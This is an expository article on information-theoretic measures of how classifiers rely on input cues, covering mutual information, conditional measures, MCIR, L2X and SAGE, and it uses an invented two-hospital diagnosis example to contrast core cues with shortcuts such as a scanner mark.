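# Information-theoretic measures of how classifiers rely on input features

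## What it means for a classifier to rely on a cue, and how information is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into horses and cars, or chest X-rays into ill and healthy. Most classifiers today learn the sorting rule from labelled examples, and the labels do not specify which properties of the input should matter. A classifier trained on X-rays may come to depend on the shape of a lesion, or on a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves in the corner of the image. Any such part or property of the input is a cue, and a classifier relies on a cue to the degree that its output depends on it. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and how observations reduce it, offers several ways to measure that degree, usually in bits. Researchers measure reliance because a classifier can do well in testing by using a cue that will be useless elsewhere.

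Accuracy does not reveal which cues a classifier relies on. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, which combines descriptions of many small image patches into one long list of numbers and applies a linear classifier to that list. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. The two classifiers did about equally well on horses. Their average precision, which measures how consistently a classifier ranks the horse pictures above the rest, was 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier. The researchers then traced each classifier's outputs back to the pixels that contributed most to them. These pixels lay on the horse and rider for the network, but often on a source tag for the Fisher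 vector classifier. The tag is a line of text that appears on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting it out weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" output considerably and left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

Only one horse picture in five had the tag, so the tag can't account for the whole score. When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps, they found that it responded to riders and wooden hurdles as well. The network's "aeroplane" output also depended partly on an incidental cue, the padding at the image borders, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue sky.

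The same thing happens at much higher accuracy. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) examined two networks that detect eyeglasses in portraits, one correct on 99.70% of test images and the other on 99.17%, and used an image generator to alter one feature of a face at a time. Among the features that repeatedly cut a network's confidence by 40% or more, 65% had to do with eyeglasses for the first network and only 41% for the second, which its testers had picked for its reported robustness to irrelevant features. (A vision-language model judged which features had to do with eyeglasses, so both percentages are rough.)

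Testing a classifier on images held back from training does little to reveal whether it relies on accidental correlations, since those images usually come from the same collection. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that the test images often contain the same accidental correlations as the training images, so the score stays high until someone uses the classifier on images from another source. They also complain that researchers study this problem under half a dozen names and mostly cite their own community. One of those names, "Clever Hans", comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

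### Predicting, encoding and using a cue

People who say that a classifier "has picked up" a cue may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

People who say that a classifier relies on a cue may mean that the cue predicts the class. Suppose a source tag predicts "horse" in a set of photographs. This is a fact about the photographs, whether or not anyone trains a classifier on them, and we can establish it by counting how often the tag appears with and without a horse.

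People who say that a classifier relies on a cue may mean that it encodes the cue. A neural network turns an image into successive lists of numbers, its internal representation, and it encodes a cue if those numbers carry information about the cue. The usual test is a probe, a small second classifier that researchers train to recover the cue from the representation. *BiasFlow* (2026), for example, considers networks that classify celebrity portraits as blond or not. A probe can be trained to recover from such a network whether the person in the portrait is male, but its accuracy measures only how recoverable that attribute is, not whether the blond-hair classifier uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, explains that the later layers of a network may never use the property that the probe decodes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*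 (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues tested this in a language model by removing features. Removing those that mattered only to a probe flipped just 6% of answers, while removing those to which the model's own output was also sensitive flipped 13 to 27%.

Or they may mean that the output depends on the cue, which we call "use" here. Cutting and pasting the source tag provides evidence of use.

A network can use a cue only if it encodes the cue, because it computes its output from its internal representation. But it can encode a cue without using it. The deep network in the horse experiment may well have encoded the tag somewhere; cutting the tag out showed only that its "horse" output barely depended on it. Whether a cue predicts the class is even less closely tied to whether a classifier uses it. A classifier can ignore a cue that predicts the class very well, and it can depend on a quirk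 of a few training images that doesn't predict the class in new images.

### Entropy, mutual information and related quantities

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable. For a class Y that takes the value y with probability p(y),

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A class label that splits the cases evenly in two has an entropy of 1 bit. A 75 to 25 split has a lower entropy, 0.811 bits, because guessing the more common class is right most of the time. For continuous variables, an integral replaces the sum, as in *Advances in Feature Selection with Mutual Information* (Verleysen, Rossi and François, 2009). The cues in the running example below are all yes-or-no, so sums are enough.

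The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once one knows X. Mutual information is the reduction:

I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Suppose the two classes of Y are equally common and X matches Y 75% of the time in each class. Then H(Y) is 1 bit and H(Y|X) is 0.811 bits, so X carries 0.189 bits about Y. This may seem low to readers used to thinking in accuracies, since 75% is halfway between chance and perfect accuracy.

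Verleysen and colleagues prefer mutual information to the ordinary correlation coefficient because it detects any kind of relation between two variables, while correlation detects only linear ones. Mutual information is also symmetric, meaning that I(Y;X) equals I(X;Y). This is convenient in calculation, but it means that a positive value doesn't show whether X affects Y, Y affects X, or something else affects both.

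Conditional mutual information is what remains between two variables once one knows a third:

I(Y;X|W) = H(Y|W) − H(Y|X,W).

If X is an exact copy of W, the information X adds about Y once W is known is 0 bits, however much X carries about Y on its own. Conditioning can also raise the value. If X and W are independent fair coin flips and Y records whether they differ, X carries 0 bits about Y on its own and 1 bit once W is known. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) includes a noisier version of this case in its tests of explanation methods, where the class depends on the product of two inputs and neither input alone helps predict it.

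The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)].

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.75, 0.25), it is 0.208 bits. Exchanging P and Q gives 0.189 bits, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. Chen and colleagues define mutual information, I(Y;X), as the divergence of the actual joint distribution of X and Y from the one they would have if they were independent but kept their individual distributions.

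Cross-entropy is the average cost, in bits, of predicting with Q when the outcomes follow P:

H(P,Q) = −Σ p(y) log₂ q(y) = H(P) + D(P‖Q).

For the same P and Q, the cross-entropy is 1.208 bits: 1 bit of uncertainty that no predictor could remove, plus 0.208 bits for using the wrong distribution. Developers train most classifiers by lowering cross-entropy. On a single image, the loss is −log₂ of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. Confident mistakes therefore produce a large loss: a probability of 0.9 gives 0.152 bits, while a probability of 0.1 gives 3.322 bits.

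One theorem constrains all of this. The data processing inequality states that if someone computes Z from X alone, by any rule, with or without added randomness, then

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X).

Processing an image cannot add information about the patient that the image lacked. In a network where each layer takes its input only from the layer before, the information about a lesion can only stay the same or shrink from the pixels to the output. This is the formal version of the remark that use requires encoding. *Before the Choice* (2026) likewise accepts that a deterministic language model's hidden states contain no knowledge absent from the complete input, and says the thing to study is how the model represents and organises what was already there. A probe may still do better on a late layer than on the raw pixels, because the layer has put the information into a form that a simple probe can extract.

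### Probabilities and decisions

A classifier normally produces a probability for each class. A threshold then turns the probability into a decision, for example "ill" if the probability of illness is 0.5 or above. Whether we treat the probability or the decision as the output matters more than one might expect.

Suppose that half of all images contain a cue, and that a classifier gives "ill" a probability of 0.9 when the cue is present and 0.6 when it is absent, with nothing else affecting the result. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels every image "ill", so the mutual information between cue and decision is 0 bits. The mutual information between the cue and the probability itself is 1 bit, because the probability shows whether the cue is present. Chen and colleagues instead treat the output as a distribution over labels and measure information about a label drawn from that distribution.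 In this example, the drawn label is "ill" 75% of the time, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. Knowing whether the cue is present reduces the entropy to an average of 0.720 bits, so the mutual information is 0.091 bits.

So the same classifier and the same cue yield 0, 0.091 or 1 bit, depending on which output is used. All three values are correct. The probability must give the largest value, by the data processing inequality, because both the decision and the drawn label derive from it. A figure for "the mutual information between cue and output" therefore means little unless the reader knows which output it refers to.

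### Two hospitals

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example. A classifier decides from an image whether a patient is ill (Y). It learns from images taken at hospital A, where half the patients are ill. These images contain two cues. The first is a lesion, C, which agrees with the diagnosis in 85% of images. It is visible in 85% of ill patients and 15% of healthy ones. The second is a scanner mark, S, which agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of images, perhaps because staff send patients who look ill to a particular machine. The two cues are independent given the diagnosis, so among ill patients the mark is just as common with a visible lesion as without one. Hospital B later installs the classifier. Fewer patients are ill there, and the mark is unrelated to illness.

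| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients who are ill | 50% | 10% |
| Lesion C visible, among ill patients | 85% | 85% |
| Lesion C visible, among healthy patients | 15% | 15% |
| Mark S present, among ill patients | 95% | 5% |
| Mark S present, among healthy patients | 5% | 5% |

Such a mark is realistic. For example, Delzer and Bender describe a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that relied on hospital-specific markers in the image.

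How much does each cue carry about the diagnosis at hospital A? Before anyone looks at the image, H(Y) is 1 bit. If the lesion is visible, the probability of illness is

(0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.85,

and if it is not visible the same calculation gives 0.15. The uncertainty that remains is equal in the two cases:

H(Y|C) = −0.85 log₂ 0.85 − 0.15 log₂ 0.15 = 0.199 + 0.411 = 0.610 bits,

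so I(Y;C) = 1 − 0.610 = 0.390 bits. For the mark,

H(Y|S) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.070 + 0.216 = 0.286 bits,

so I(Y;S) = 1 − 0.286 = 0.714 bits.

These figures describe hospital A's images, not a classifier, and different classifiers could use the two cues very differently. One that combined them as well as possible would put the probability of illness at 0.991 when both are present and at 0.770 when only the mark is. At a threshold of 0.5, its decision would follow the mark on every image, and the lesion would change only its confidence. At a threshold of 0.8, it would diagnose illness only when both cues are present. The cues also overlap. Neither influences the other, but because each tracks the diagnosis, they agree in 81.5% of images (0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.05).

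The lesion is a core cue, meaning a cue whose relation to the class should hold wherever people will use the classifier. The mark is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the class in the training data but not in another setting that matters. Many papers call this a spurious feature. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) require that a spurious feature add information about the target beyond what the core feature carries during training, but not during deployment. The mark meets this condition because, in the notation above, I(Y;S|C) is positive at hospital A and zero at hospital B. Their condition constrains only the spurious feature, so it would allow a "core" feature's relation to the target to change between the two hospitals. The term as used here does not allow this, so the lesion must appear at the same rate in ill patients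 at both hospitals, and likewise in healthy patients.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, collect three earlier definitions of "shortcut": a feature that fails when the data change, a feature whose correlation with the class is not causal, and a feature that tiny, deliberate changes to the input can overturn. To be more exact, they require a core feature to match the class in every case. This requirement makes their proofs possible, but few medical signs would meet it. For example, a lesion that indicates the correct class 85% of the time would not count as a core feature.

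Under any of these definitions, the size of the mutual information does not show whether a cue is core or spurious. The shortcut at hospital A carries nearly twice as many bits as the core cue. *FiLoRA* (2026) ranked groups of features by their mutual information with the labels in several real datasets, and also found that the ranking alone could not distinguish core features from spurious ones.

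### Four views of what to measure

Researchers disagree about what to call reliance, and their definitions fall into four groups. The first defines it as the statistical dependence between the cue and the classifier's output on unaltered images. *MCIR* (2026), for example, computes the conditional mutual information between the output and one feature given related features. The second counts only what the cue contributes to correct answers, measured by how much higher the classifier's loss would be without it. The third measures reliance by changing or hiding the cue and observing what happens to the output, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag. The fourth leaves out the classifier and measures how much information each cue in a dataset carries about the class. This calculation gave 0.390 and 0.714 bits for hospital A.

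## Measuring the dependence between a cue and the classifier's output

The most direct measure of reliance is the mutual information between the classifier's output f(X), or f for short, and a cue C:

I(f;C) = H(f) − H(f|C).

The mutual information between a cue and the classifier's output is how much, on average, learning whether the cue is present reduces uncertainty about the output. For a yes-or-no cue and a yes-or-no decision, an investigator runs the classifier on a batch of images, records whether each image contains the cue and what the classifier decided, and counts the four combinations.

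Mutual information between the cue and the classifier's output is a reasonable first measure. It requires only the outputs and a record of the cue in each image, so the same procedure works for a neural network, a decision tree or a commercial product whose workings are secret. The images don't need a diagnosis. Recording the cue is easy for a scanner mark, but for a lesion it may take a radiologist. Mutual information also detects dependence that correlation misses. Suppose a third of the images are dark, a third medium and a third bright, and a classifier labels only the dark and bright ones "ill". The correlation between brightness and decision is zero because the two ends cancel out, but the mutual information is 0.918 bits, which is all the uncertainty in the decision.

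I(f;C) is zero if and only if the output and the cue are independent, which means that the classifier reaches each decision just as often with the cue as without it. The classifier can still use the cue in this case, because two cues can matter only in combination, like the pair of coin flips earlier. An investigator who suspects this has to measure the cues together.

### A cue that the classifier never uses

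The trouble starts when cues are correlated. Take a classifier at hospital A that simply copies the scanner mark S, so that it says "ill" whenever the mark is present. Then I(f;S) is 1 bit, as it should be. The lesion C plays no part in the computation. But lesion and mark agree in 81.5% of images, so lesion and decision agree in 81.5% of images too, and

I(f;C) = 1 − H(f|C) = 1 − (0.241 + 0.450) = 0.309 bits.

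The arithmetic is correct, and more data would not change the figure. If the hospital wants to know whether patients with a visible lesion get the diagnosis more often than patients without one, 0.309 bits is a correct answer, however the dependence arises. But the figure is misleading as a measure of what the classifier uses, because painting over every lesion would not change any of its decisions.

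Conditioning is the usual reply. Instead of comparing all images with a lesion to all images without one, the investigator compares images that have the same value of S. Among images with the mark, the copying classifier says "ill" every time, lesion or no lesion, and among images without the mark it never does. So

I(f;C|S) = H(f|S) − H(f|C,S) = 0 − 0 = 0 bits.

The conditional measure would be of little use if it were always zero for the lesion. A useful comparison is a classifier that uses the lesion, outputting "ill" only when the lesion and the mark are both present.

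| Bits at hospital A | Copies the mark | Requires both cues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I(f;S) | 1 | 0.630 |
| I(f;C) | 0.309 | 0.630 |
| I(f;S\|C) | 0.691 | 0.345 |
| I(f;C\|S) | 0 | 0.345 |

The lesion's conditional value clearly separates the two classifiers, but the mark's conditional value understates how much the copying classifier relies on the mark. That classifier depends only on the mark, yet the mark's conditional value is only 0.691 bits, because it excludes the part of the decision that the lesion already predicts. If two cues always occur together, both conditional values are zero, whichever cue the classifier uses.

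Conditioning also works only for cues that someone has recorded. If nobody at hospital A has noticed the mark, nobody can condition on it, and the measured dependence between the lesion and the classifier's output stays at 0.309 bits.

### Normalising the values

Mutual information in bits is hard to compare across cues and classifiers because I(f;C) can never exceed the entropy of the output or the entropy of the cue, so a rare cue always has a low value. A classifier that copies a cue present in 5% of images has an I(f;C) of only 0.286 bits, although it relies on that cue completely. Dividing by H(f) gives the share of the output's uncertainty that the cue accounts for, which is 1 in this case. The normalized value no longer shows the absolute amount of information, so a classifier that labels one image in ten thousand "ill", always because of one cue, also scores 1.

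The Mutual Correlation Impact Ratio, or MCIR, combines normalising with conditioning. It is the subject of *MCIR*, a preprint from October 2026, and it addresses a practical problem with conditioning. Twenty yes-or-no cues have over a million possible combinations, and no dataset contains enough images of each. The method therefore conditions each cue only on a small neighbourhood N of cues that are strongly related to it. Write U for I(f;C|N), the information that the cue adds to its neighbours, and J for I(f;C,N), the information that cue and neighbours carry together. The score is

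MCIR = 2U / (U + J).

The score lies between 0 and 1 because U can't be larger than J. For the copying classifier at hospital A, with each cue as the other's neighbour, the mark scores 2 × 0.691 / (0.691 + 1) = 0.817 and the lesion scores 0. For the classifier that requires both cues, each scores 0.523.

The software first shortlists neighbours, usually by pairwise correlation. It then chooses one neighbourhood size for all cues, based on how much the ranking of cues changes between random resamples of the data, how much dependence the neighbourhood leaves out, and how large the neighbourhood is. Finally, it estimates U and J for each cue and ranks the cues by score.

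Some of the guarantees concern the exact score, before any estimation. The score is zero exactly when the cue and output are independent given the neighbours, and changing a cue's units doesn't affect it. It is 1 when the cue carries some information and its neighbours, on their own, carry none. This last property can make rankings misleading. A cue that carries a thousandth of a bit, with uninformative neighbours, scores 1 and outranks the mark, which scores 0.817 even though it determines every decision. For the same reason, an empty neighbourhood gives every informative cue a score of 1, and *MCIR* leaves that case out of its rankings. Readers should ask for U in bits as well as the score.

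The error in rankings estimated from finite data can also be bounded. Suppose every estimated information value is within δ of the true one, U + J is at least c for every cue in the ranking, and δ is at most c/4. Then the share of pairs of cues in the wrong order is at most 16Mδ/c. M describes how tightly the true scores crowd together, and it is at least 1 because all scores lie between 0 and 1. So to guarantee that no more than a tenth of the pairs are in the wrong order, every estimate must be within c/160 of the truth, even when M is 1. This condition is demanding because estimators of conditional information have their own biases.

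The test results were mixed. MCIR did best in a simulation of household electricity use, where a model predicts consumption from four main inputs and the researchers added noisy copies of the most important one. They measured how much the ranking of the four original inputs changed, on a scale from 0 (unchanged) to 2 (reversed). With ten or more copies, the ranking by ordinary mutual information changed by 1.27 to 1.33, and the ranking by MCIR changed by about 0.5. With five copies, however, the mutual information ranking didn't change, while the MCIR ranking changed by 0.47. The test is coarse because four inputs form only six pairs.

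On real data, the researchers tested each ranking by removing its highest-ranked features, expecting a better ranking to make the model's performance fall faster. In a network that classifies small photographs, removing the top 128 of 2,048 internal features cut accuracy from 96% to 84% under the MCIR ranking and to 90% under the ordinary one. In models of electricity demand in five Norwegian regions, however, predictions deteriorated more slowly under MCIR than under any of the three rival rankings, in every region. This result counts against MCIR less than it appears to, because a feature that the model uses heavily can score low on MCIR if its neighbours carry the same information. A removal test therefore partly measures something that MCIR isn't designed to measure.

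*MCIR* also reports a case where the method fails. The researchers built an output that depended mainly on a feature that was the product of two independent inputs. The inputs had almost no pairwise correlation with their product, so the shortlist did not capture the connection. On average, the method ranked only 61% of the three features that directly entered the output in the top five, while ordinary mutual information ranked all three there every time.

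### When nobody has listed the cues

All of this presupposes a list of cues. Learning to Explain, or L2X, the method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, does without one. It treats the pieces of the input itself, such as words or patches of an image, as the candidates, and looks for the few that carry the most information about the model's output. The choice can differ from one input to the next. In training, the method repeats four steps:

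1. A neural network called the selector takes the whole input and gives each piece a weight.
2. The method draws up to k pieces at random, favouring those with high weights, and replaces everything else with zeros.
3. A second network tries to predict the output of the model under study from what is left.
4. Both networks adjust so that the prediction improves.

Better prediction means more information because of an inequality. Let Z be the model's output, treated as a label drawn from its probabilities, and let X_S be the pieces that the selector keeps. For any second network q,

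I(X_S;Z) ≥ H(Z) + E[log₂ q(Z|X_S)],

where E denotes the average over inputs and outputs. The model under study doesn't change, so H(Z) is fixed, and raising the average log-probability raises a floor under the mutual information. The gap between floor and true value is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which vanishes if q predicts perfectly well from the pieces it gets. Drawing whole pieces is an all-or-nothing choice that ordinary training methods can't adjust gradually, so L2X uses a smooth approximation to it. No step requires correct labels.

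Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. The reviews averaged 231 words. L2X selected ten words from each, and when the network received only those ten, its classification matched the one it gave the full review in over 90% of cases. People who read only the ten words agreed with the network's classification 84.4% of the time, slightly more often than people who read the whole review (83.3%). For a network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, four of an image's 49 patches were enough to reproduce 95.8% of its predictions. On artificial data, where the relevant inputs were known, L2X found them more reliably than five other methods in two of four tests and was among the best in the other two.

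A serious objection to the objective is that the selector's choice of pieces, or mask, can itself encode the classifier's output. The selector has access to the whole input, and the second network can detect which pieces the selector kept because the rest are zeros. If L2X were applied to the classifier that copies the scanner mark, the selector could keep a patch of grey background in the top left corner when the mark is present and one in the bottom right corner when it is absent. The second network would learn that top left means "ill" and predict every output correctly, but each explanation would be a patch of empty background.

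The chain rule makes the problem precise. If M is the mask, the second network has access to

I(X_S,M;Z) = I(M;Z) + I(X_S;Z|M).

Training rewards the sum, and the first term can account for all of it. Choosing four patches out of 49 allows 211,876 different masks, and two are enough to encode a yes-or-no answer.

One reply is to test the selection on something that had no part in the training. Chen and colleagues did this by giving the ten words to the original network and to people. Neither could have learned a private code between the selector and the second network, so the agreement of 84 to 90% is evidence that the words themselves point to the verdict. It doesn't show that those words determined the verdict on the full review. A long, mixed review contains plenty of both praise and complaint. A selector that has inferred a positive verdict can pick ten words of praise, and the original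 network will classify them as positive even if other words determined its verdict on the full review.

A more thorough remedy is to train the second network on random masks and then freeze it before training the selector. The mask is independent of the output while the second network trains, so there is no code to learn. The drawback is that one network must predict well from every possible subset. Using the same mask for every input also makes I(M;Z) zero, but it gives up explanations of individual cases, the main attraction of L2X.

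L2X also doesn't assign a number of bits to each piece. Davis, Bhatt and colleagues (2019) tried to do this in *On Network Science and Mutual Information for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*. They estimated the information passing along each connection of a network, multiplied the values along every path from an input to an output, and added up the paths. The result is hard to interpret because a product of mutual informations is not itself a quantity of information. Their main numerical test doesn't clarify it. They compared the resulting scores with raw mutual information using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely separate ones. Their method got 1.0, the worst possible score, while an existing technique called Integrated Gradients got 0.25, but Davis and colleagues interpreted this as a success for their method.

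### Comparing a network with a simpler classifier

The "cue" in these formulas need not be part of the input. It can be the output of another classifier, which turns the question into how much of a network's success a simpler rule accounts for. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, used this idea to study how networks learn. Let F be the network's answer, L the answer of a linear classifier (one that adds up weighted inputs and applies a threshold) and Y the correct class. Their measure is

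μ(F;L) = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L).

I(F;Y) is the network's performance in bits, and I(F;Y|L) is what the network adds once the linear classifier's answer is known. If it adds nothing, μ equals I(F;Y), meaning that the linear classifier explains all of the network's performance. μ can be negative when the two answers are more informative together than separately, though Nakkiran and colleagues show that this doesn't happen when, for example, both classifiers are reasonably accurate. Unlike I(f;C), μ requires correct labels.

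They trained networks on four two-class problems: handwritten digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9, animals against objects, an arbitrary split of the ten CIFAR-10 photograph classes into two groups of five, and an artificial problem. Until the network did as well as the linear classifier, μ stayed close to I(F;Y), so a linear rule could explain nearly everything the network had learned. The network then improved further, but μ levelled off instead of falling, so the network kept what it had learned first.

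μ can be above zero for two classifiers simply because both are often right. The copying classifier at hospital A, whose performance is 0.714 bits, never uses the lesion. Yet if L is the rule "ill when a lesion is visible", I(F;Y|L) is 0.405 bits and μ is 0.309 bits, 43% of the performance. Nakkiran and colleagues allowed for this by building a comparison rule that was exactly as informative about the class as the linear classifier but otherwise random. On the split of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes, the random rule accounted for 31% of the network's performance at the end of the early phase, and the linear classifier accounted for 80%.

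The difference between 80% and 31% is more informative than the 80% alone. Even so, it is probably a little overstated, because several linear classifiers did equally well on this problem and the researchers picked the one that best matched the network. The finding is seven years old, comes from two-class tasks, and describes the course of training more than the finished classifier. Still, it suggests that a network may learn a cue early and keep using it if a linear rule can exploit that cue.

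### Information inside the network

Researchers have also measured mutual information at the network's internal representation instead of its output. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, studied how much of an image network is devoted to object shape and how much to texture. Earlier researchers had looked only at networks' final answers to pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and had concluded that networks trained on ordinary photographs mostly follow texture.

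Islam and colleagues took photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012 and used an image-editing network to repaint each one in five textures. This gave them two kinds of image pair: the same photograph in two textures, which share a shape, and photographs of different objects in one texture, which share a texture. They fed both images of a pair to a network and compared the activity of each neuron. If a neuron carries shape, its activity should be similar for two images of the same shape. Over many pairs, they computed the correlation ρ between a neuron's two activities. If the activities follow a bell curve, ρ puts a floor under the mutual information:

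I ≥ −½ log(1 − ρ²).

Summing the correlations over all neurons gave one score for shape and one for texture. A softmax then converted these scores, together with a baseline, into shares of the network's 2,048 final-stage neurons.

| Network and training images | Shape | Texture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50, ordinary photographs | 349 | 692 |
| ResNet50, repainted photographs | 536 | 477 |
| ResNet50, both, then ordinary photographs again | 376 | 640 |
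| ResNet152, ordinary photographs | 371 | 661 |
| BagNet9, ordinary photographs | 276 | 841 |

ResNet50 and ResNet152 are standard image networks with 50 and 152 layers. Training on photographs with misleading textures raised the shape figure by more than half. Most of the increase came in the last of the network's five stages, where the shape share rose from 17.0% to 26.2%. In the first stage, the shape share was 12.5% for every version of ResNet50.

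The neuron numbers in the table come from a softmax over the category scores, not from counting individual neurons. A softmax gives every category a share above zero, even one with a score of zero. BagNet9 gets 276 shape neurons, only 73 fewer than ResNet50, although it processes patches only nine pixels wide and can hardly represent the outline of a whole object. The differences between networks are therefore more informative than the totals.

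More importantly, the figures measure how much the networks encode shape, not how much they use it to classify. The networks with more shape neurons also followed shape more in earlier tests of their answers, but that comparison covers only three versions of one network. Showing that a network relies on shape would still require measuring I(f;C) at the output, or changing the shape and seeing whether the answer changes.

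## Measuring how much a cue helps the classifier to be right

The mutual information between a cue and the classifier's output doesn't depend on whether the output is correct. A cue that raises a patient's predicted probability of illness from 0.5 to 0.9 counts the same whether the patient is ill or healthy. An alternative is to measure reliance by how much worse the classifier does without the cue, either because it makes more wrong decisions or because it gives the correct class a lower probability.

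Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) take this view in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. One practical reason to take it is that a hospital installs a classifier to get diagnoses right, so it will usually want to know how much each cue contributes to that. Unlike mutual information, the measure can also be negative, so it can reveal cues that make predictions worse. However, it requires knowing the correct diagnosis for every image in the test.

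### Predictive power

The predictive power of a set of cues is the fall in a classifier's expected loss when it has those cues, compared with having none. The difficulty is that a classifier built for whole images can't simply do without the scanner mark. Covert and colleagues leave the classifier as it is and average its outputs over the values that the missing cues might take. For a set of cues G with the values x_G, the restricted classifier is

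f_G(x_G) = E[f(X) | X_G = x_G].

Take the ideal classifier at hospital A, which outputs the true probability of illness given both cues. Suppose it has the lesion but not the mark, and the lesion is visible. The mark is present in 81.5% of such images. The classifier outputs 0.991 with both cues and 0.230 with the lesion alone, so its average output is

0.815 × 0.991 + 0.185 × 0.230 = 0.85,

which is exactly the probability of illness given a visible lesion. With no cues at all, it outputs the average over all images, 0.5.

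Write f_∅ for the classifier with no cues. The predictive power of G is then

v_f(G) = E[loss of f_∅] − E[loss of f_G].

With cross-entropy as the loss, this has a simple relation to mutual information. Splitting the cross-entropy into entropy and divergence, as before, gives the restricted classifier's average loss:

E[−log₂ f_G(Y|X_G)] = H(Y|X_G) + E[D(p(Y|X_G)‖f_G)].

The loss without cues is H(Y) + D(p(Y)‖f_∅). Subtracting gives

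v_f(G) = I(Y;X_G) + D(p(Y)‖f_∅) − E[D(p(Y|X_G)‖f_G)].

For the ideal classifier, both divergences are zero because averaging true probabilities gives true probabilities, as with the lesion. Its predictive power is therefore exactly I(Y;X_G), as Covert and colleagues prove. For any other classifier, the two divergences remain, but the divergence without cues is never larger than the divergence with cues, because averaging pairs of distributions can't increase the average divergence between them. So a classifier's predictive power is at most the information in its cues, and it is less when the classifier uses that information badly.

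### Sharing the credit between cues

At hospital A, the ideal classifier's predictive power is 0.390 bits with the lesion alone, 0.714 with the mark alone and 0.795 with both. The separate values add up to 1.104 bits, more than the value for both cues together, because the cues provide some of the same information. Someone who wants one number per cue has to decide how to divide the 0.795 bits between them.

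Covert and colleagues measure each cue's contribution with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among players. Their measure, Shapley additive global importance (SAGE), adds the cues one at a time and records how much the classifier improves with each addition. A cue's score is its average improvement over every possible order.

| Bits at hospital A | Mark S earns | Lesion C earns |
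| --- | --- | --- |
| S joins first | 0.714 | 0.081 |
| C joins first | 0.405 | 0.390 |
| SAGE (average) | 0.559 | 0.236 |

For d cues, the score of cue i is

φ_i = (1/d) Σ [v_f(G ∪ {i}) − v_f(G)] / (d−1 choose |G|),

where the sum runs over every set G that leaves out cue i. For the ideal classifier, each difference in square brackets is the conditional mutual information I(Y;X_i|X_G), so no score can be negative. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies five conditions of fairness. Among them are that the scores add up to the total, that cues with identical contributions get identical scores, and that a cue which never contributes gets zero.

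Nobody can evaluate every set when the cues are the 784 pixels of a small image, so the software samples:

1. It picks a labelled example and a random order of the cues.
2. It starts from the classifier's average output and computes the loss on that example.
3. It reveals the next cue, fills in the hidden ones with many sampled values, averages the resulting outputs and computes the loss again.
4. It credits the fall in loss to the cue it has just revealed, and continues until no cue is hidden.
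5. It repeats all this with new examples and orders, and averages each cue's credits.

Step 3 should use values that occur alongside the visible cues, but sampling those requires a model of how the cues vary together. Covert and colleagues instead draw the hidden values from the whole dataset, regardless of the visible cues. Luther, König and Grosse-Wentrup (2023), in *Efficient SAGE Estimation via Causal Structure Learning*, object that this can produce combinations that never occur, and that the scores then lose their link to information in the data. At hospital A, drawing from the whole dataset would change the credits to 0.638 bits for the mark and 0.156 bits for the lesion. Researchers still dispute which average suits correlated cues.

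Luther and colleagues keep the realistic values and instead save time by skipping every step where the revealed cue can add no information. They find these steps by first learning a graph of which cues are independent of the class given which others. On twelve artificial datasets, their estimates converged to the same values as ordinary SAGE, and the share of time saved was roughly the share of steps skipped.

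### Credit without any change of decision

The lesion's 0.236 bits reflect changes only in the ideal classifier's confidence, because with a threshold of 0.5 the classifier's decision follows the mark on every image.

Whether this counts as reliance depends on how the hospital uses the output. The lesion matters if doctors use the probabilities to decide whom to examine first, but it makes no difference to any patient if they only read the yes-or-no decision.

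SAGE would still credit the lesion if it used accuracy instead of cross-entropy. The lesion alone raises accuracy from 50% to 85%, the mark alone raises it to 95%, and both together also reach 95%. SAGE would therefore credit the mark with 27.5 percentage points and the lesion with 17.5. All of the lesion's points come from the order in which SAGE adds it first, while the mark is missing, but at hospital A the classifier always has both cues. With cross-entropy, the same order supplies 0.195 of the lesion's 0.236 bits.

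Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) argue in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* that SAGE fails the definition its inventors started from, under which a cue is important if the model does worse without it. They simulated two cues with a correlation of 0.6 and a target that depended only on the first. SAGE also gave the second a positive score, although a model that has the first cue does just as well without the second. They propose that any measure of importance should be zero exactly when a cue adds no information about the target beyond what the other cues provide.

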